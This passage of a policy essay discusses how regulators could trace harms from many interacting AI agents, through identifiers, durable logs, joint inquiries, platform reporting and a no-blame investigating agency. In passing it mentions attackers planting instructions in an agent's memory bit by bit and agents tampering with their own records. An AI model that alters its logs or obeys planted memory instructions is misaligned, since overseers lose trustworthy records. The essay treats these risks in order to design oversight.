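Requiring agents to identify themselves everywhere would also let websites track what people's agents do. Chan and colleagues suggest revealing the full identity only to authorised parties, such as those taking legal action, or revealing only that a real person is responsible for the agent. The CAT now works similarly, in that regulators can follow a code but have to request the name behind it.

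Identifiers do not depend on a vendor's logs, so they could cover agents on self-hosted models, which the marker protocol cannot trace. They could also cover simple rule-based programs. But an owner can hide an agent by leaving the identifier off. A marketplace can refuse unidentified agents, much as a stock exchange takes orders only through known firms. This would be harder on a public website, where an unidentified agent must be told apart from an ordinary visitor. If such an agent runs on a hosted model, the protocol of Chocron and colleagues is a useful fallback.

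Even perfect identifiers show only which agents took part, not how they affected one another. They also do not require anyone to report what happened.

### What the logs would have to contain

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs throughout their lifetime, and companies must retain the logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how to record an agent's tool use, changes to its memory or tasks it hands to others. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, and they would not cover the forty agents anyway, since none is high-risk.

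Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. Outsiders needed four months to connect the RubyGems packages publicly with OpenAI, and economists studied German fuel prices years after the software spread. Harm that builds up slowly may become visible only after companies have deleted the earliest logs. Pustozerova and her co-authors have a similar worry about attackers who plant instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time.

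They drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what investigators would need. Their subject is attacks on agents, but most of the list would suit accidents too:

- the messages the agent exchanged with users and other agents, and the reasoning it wrote
- the tools it could use and the ones it did use
- what it read from memory and what it wrote there
- where its outside information came from, and which version it read
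- who started each task, and whose permissions the agent used for each action
- how much freedom it had by design, and how much it had in practice

The version of a source matters because the source can change after an agent reads it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash kept only a link to a document that a researcher later edited. A log containing only the link would not show which instructions Ash had seen.

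The same experts describe incidents that arise from the interaction between components that each work as expected. They do not settle how to document such behaviour or how much time before and after an event the logs must cover.

Logs from different companies also need comparable clocks. Suppose one firm's log records a sale at 2:00:00.100 and another's records one at 2:00:00.140. If either clock could be wrong by a tenth of a second, an investigator can't tell which agent might have reacted to the other. The CAT has rules on synchronising clocks for this reason, but most AI agents aren't subject to any such rules.

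Detailed logging costs money, and logs that contain customers' messages are a privacy risk. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nugteren recommends that companies decide how much detail to log, and how long to keep it, in proportion to the risk. That is sensible for a single agent, but harder to apply when agents interact. An agent that orders lettuce looks harmless on its own, so its owner would have little reason to keep detailed logs before forty such agents start cancelling one another's deliveries.

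Agents can also tamper with records. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store logs in a form that is hard to alter, though they say doing this efficiently needs more research. Keeping a second record elsewhere, for example with whoever received the agent's message, would help. Neither record would prompt a company to look for an incident it has not noticed.

### An inquiry across several companies

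Logs held by forty firms are of limited use until somebody combines them. Nugteren recommends that the European Commission and its AI Office issue guidance on joint investigations of harm from interacting systems. The guidance would specify when companies must coordinate, the minimum they should share, and the AI Office's role when an incident crosses borders. She would test public disclosure of the results in voluntary pilots before turning any of this into formal standards. She also wants European standards bodies to develop common requirements for agent identifiers and for logs that span several providers.

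Even with identifiers and separate logs, nobody sees the whole event. To address this for the forty firms, the guidance might require every firm with an active agent in a market to preserve its logs and hand over the relevant ten minutes once losses there pass a certain amount. No firm would have to admit, or even suspect, that its own agent was at fault.

Guidance does not work well for this, because a company that refuses to cooperate may face no penalty. Companies would have reasons to refuse. The logs could reveal a trading strategy, a customer's plans or how a developer trained its model. OpenAI limited what outside investigators could quote about its agents' reasoning for a similar reason. Rivals that exchange confidential data may also face legal action under competition law, as the case against RealPage illustrates.

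Sending the logs to a public authority would avoid most of these problems. The authority could compare all the records and publish an account without showing one firm's strategy to another. It would still need staff who can analyse the logs and a secure place to keep them. It would also need to hear of the incident soon enough to stop firms from deleting the evidence.

### Reports from people outside the companies

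Outsiders sometimes notice a harm before the companies do, as Eisen did with the booksellers' prices. Nugteren recommends a formal channel for users, researchers and civil society groups to send European authorities substantiated reports of incidents involving several agents. She argues that outsiders are well placed to see similar behaviour in different companies' systems, effects across a whole market, and small harms that accumulate for one group of people.

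Such reports partly make up for the lack of a duty to report, because they do not depend on a company recognising its own involvement. But they cannot supply the missing records. A driver may notice that two petrol stations always match each other's prices without knowing whether either uses software to do so, so the authority that receives the report must be able to demand the logs. It would also have to sort useful reports from mistaken or malicious ones, which is presumably why Nugteren asks for evidence with each report.

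Any reporting system can itself cause harm. Pustozerova and her co-authors describe how someone could attack a company just to make it file a report that might reveal trade secrets. Publishing only totals would help, but a rival could still work out the company's figures by submitting carefully chosen reports and seeing how the totals change. Companies increasingly use AI agents to write and analyse reports, and an attacker could manipulate those agents too.

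One option is to keep much more evidence than anyone publishes. Investigators could see full logs under strict conditions, while the public would see reports that group many incidents into broad categories. But harms involving agents from several developers may be rare. A category narrow enough to show that one had happened might identify the companies, and in a broader category readers couldn't tell it from chatbot errors.

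Fear of disclosure can also discourage reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues say that under the Biological Weapons Convention, concern about exposing intellectual property has led to under-reporting.

### Reports from the platform where agents meet

Lawmakers could also require the marketplace or platform that agents use to report. Amazon could see both booksellers' prices, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange could see every E-Mini order in sequence. Finance offers a precedent, since exchanges already report to the CAT. European and Californian law instead puts the duty first on AI providers or developers, each of which sees only part of an interaction.

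In the food version of the forty-firm case, an online wholesale market might have a record of every cancellation, all timed by one clock. The law could require the market to report when cancellations exceed some multiple of their normal level or when losses pass a fixed amount. The market would not need to know which agent was at fault, or even which customers were agents. This would make the whole event much easier to see and give at least one company a clear duty to report.

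The platform's operator would still not know why an agent acted, because the agent's reasoning and instructions are in the deployer's logs. It would also miss anything that happened on other platforms, as each exchange did in the 2010 flash crash. And it might have a reason to withhold records, because its own rules can contribute to the harm.

Small platforms could not reasonably carry this duty. The owner of the little-used German wiki where OpenAI's agents posted, for example, could hardly have employed compliance staff. A size threshold would exempt such sites, but agents could then meet on them unobserved.

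### Investigators who do not assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not decide who is liable, and claimants can't use the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar agency for AI incidents could decide to investigate based on the size of the harm, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

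European law already works this way for large blackouts, but the panel that studied the Iberian blackout included people from organisations whose conduct was in question. A permanent agency could be more independent and would not have to recruit a new team for each event.

An investigative agency could also set the terms of its own inquiries. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the period that outside investigators could examine. An agency with legal powers could have asked for earlier logs and questioned the managers who let the tests continue. If several developers had been involved, it could have obtained records from all of them. Of all the proposals, this one would best allow someone to see the whole event, if lawmakers gave the agency the power to demand evidence.

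The agency would still need to hear about incidents, and companies may keep quiet if they expect punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues point to a European aviation regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", which protects people who report incidents from being punished. The regulation also requires authorities to remove identifying details. They suggest a similar approach for the AI Act.

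If this protection let a company report a careless mistake and escape all consequences, its victims would have good reason to object. Lawmakers could exclude deliberate wrongdoing and serious negligence, and leave other regulators free to investigate separately, as British regulators did when they fined Citigroup for poor controls. But a company that expects a fine from one agency will be less candid with another. Victims may also have to gather their own evidence if they can't rely on the safety agency's findings in court.

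The long argument over the 2010 flash crash suggests that such an agency would not always find an agreed cause, but it may not need to. The exchanges proposed trading pauses for individual shares before anyone knew what had started the crash. A pause can limit the damage whether the first sale came from a mutual fund, a spoofer or frightened investors.

For the five equal sellers, an investigator could likewise recommend a limit on sales per minute without deciding whether each seller was a cause, part of a cause or a fifth of one. The limit would also slow honest traders on calm days. Investigators could not set aside the question of cause where the choice of remedy depends on it. For example, if delayed price data drove traders out of the market in 2010, regulators would need to repair the data feed, which a limit on sales would not do.
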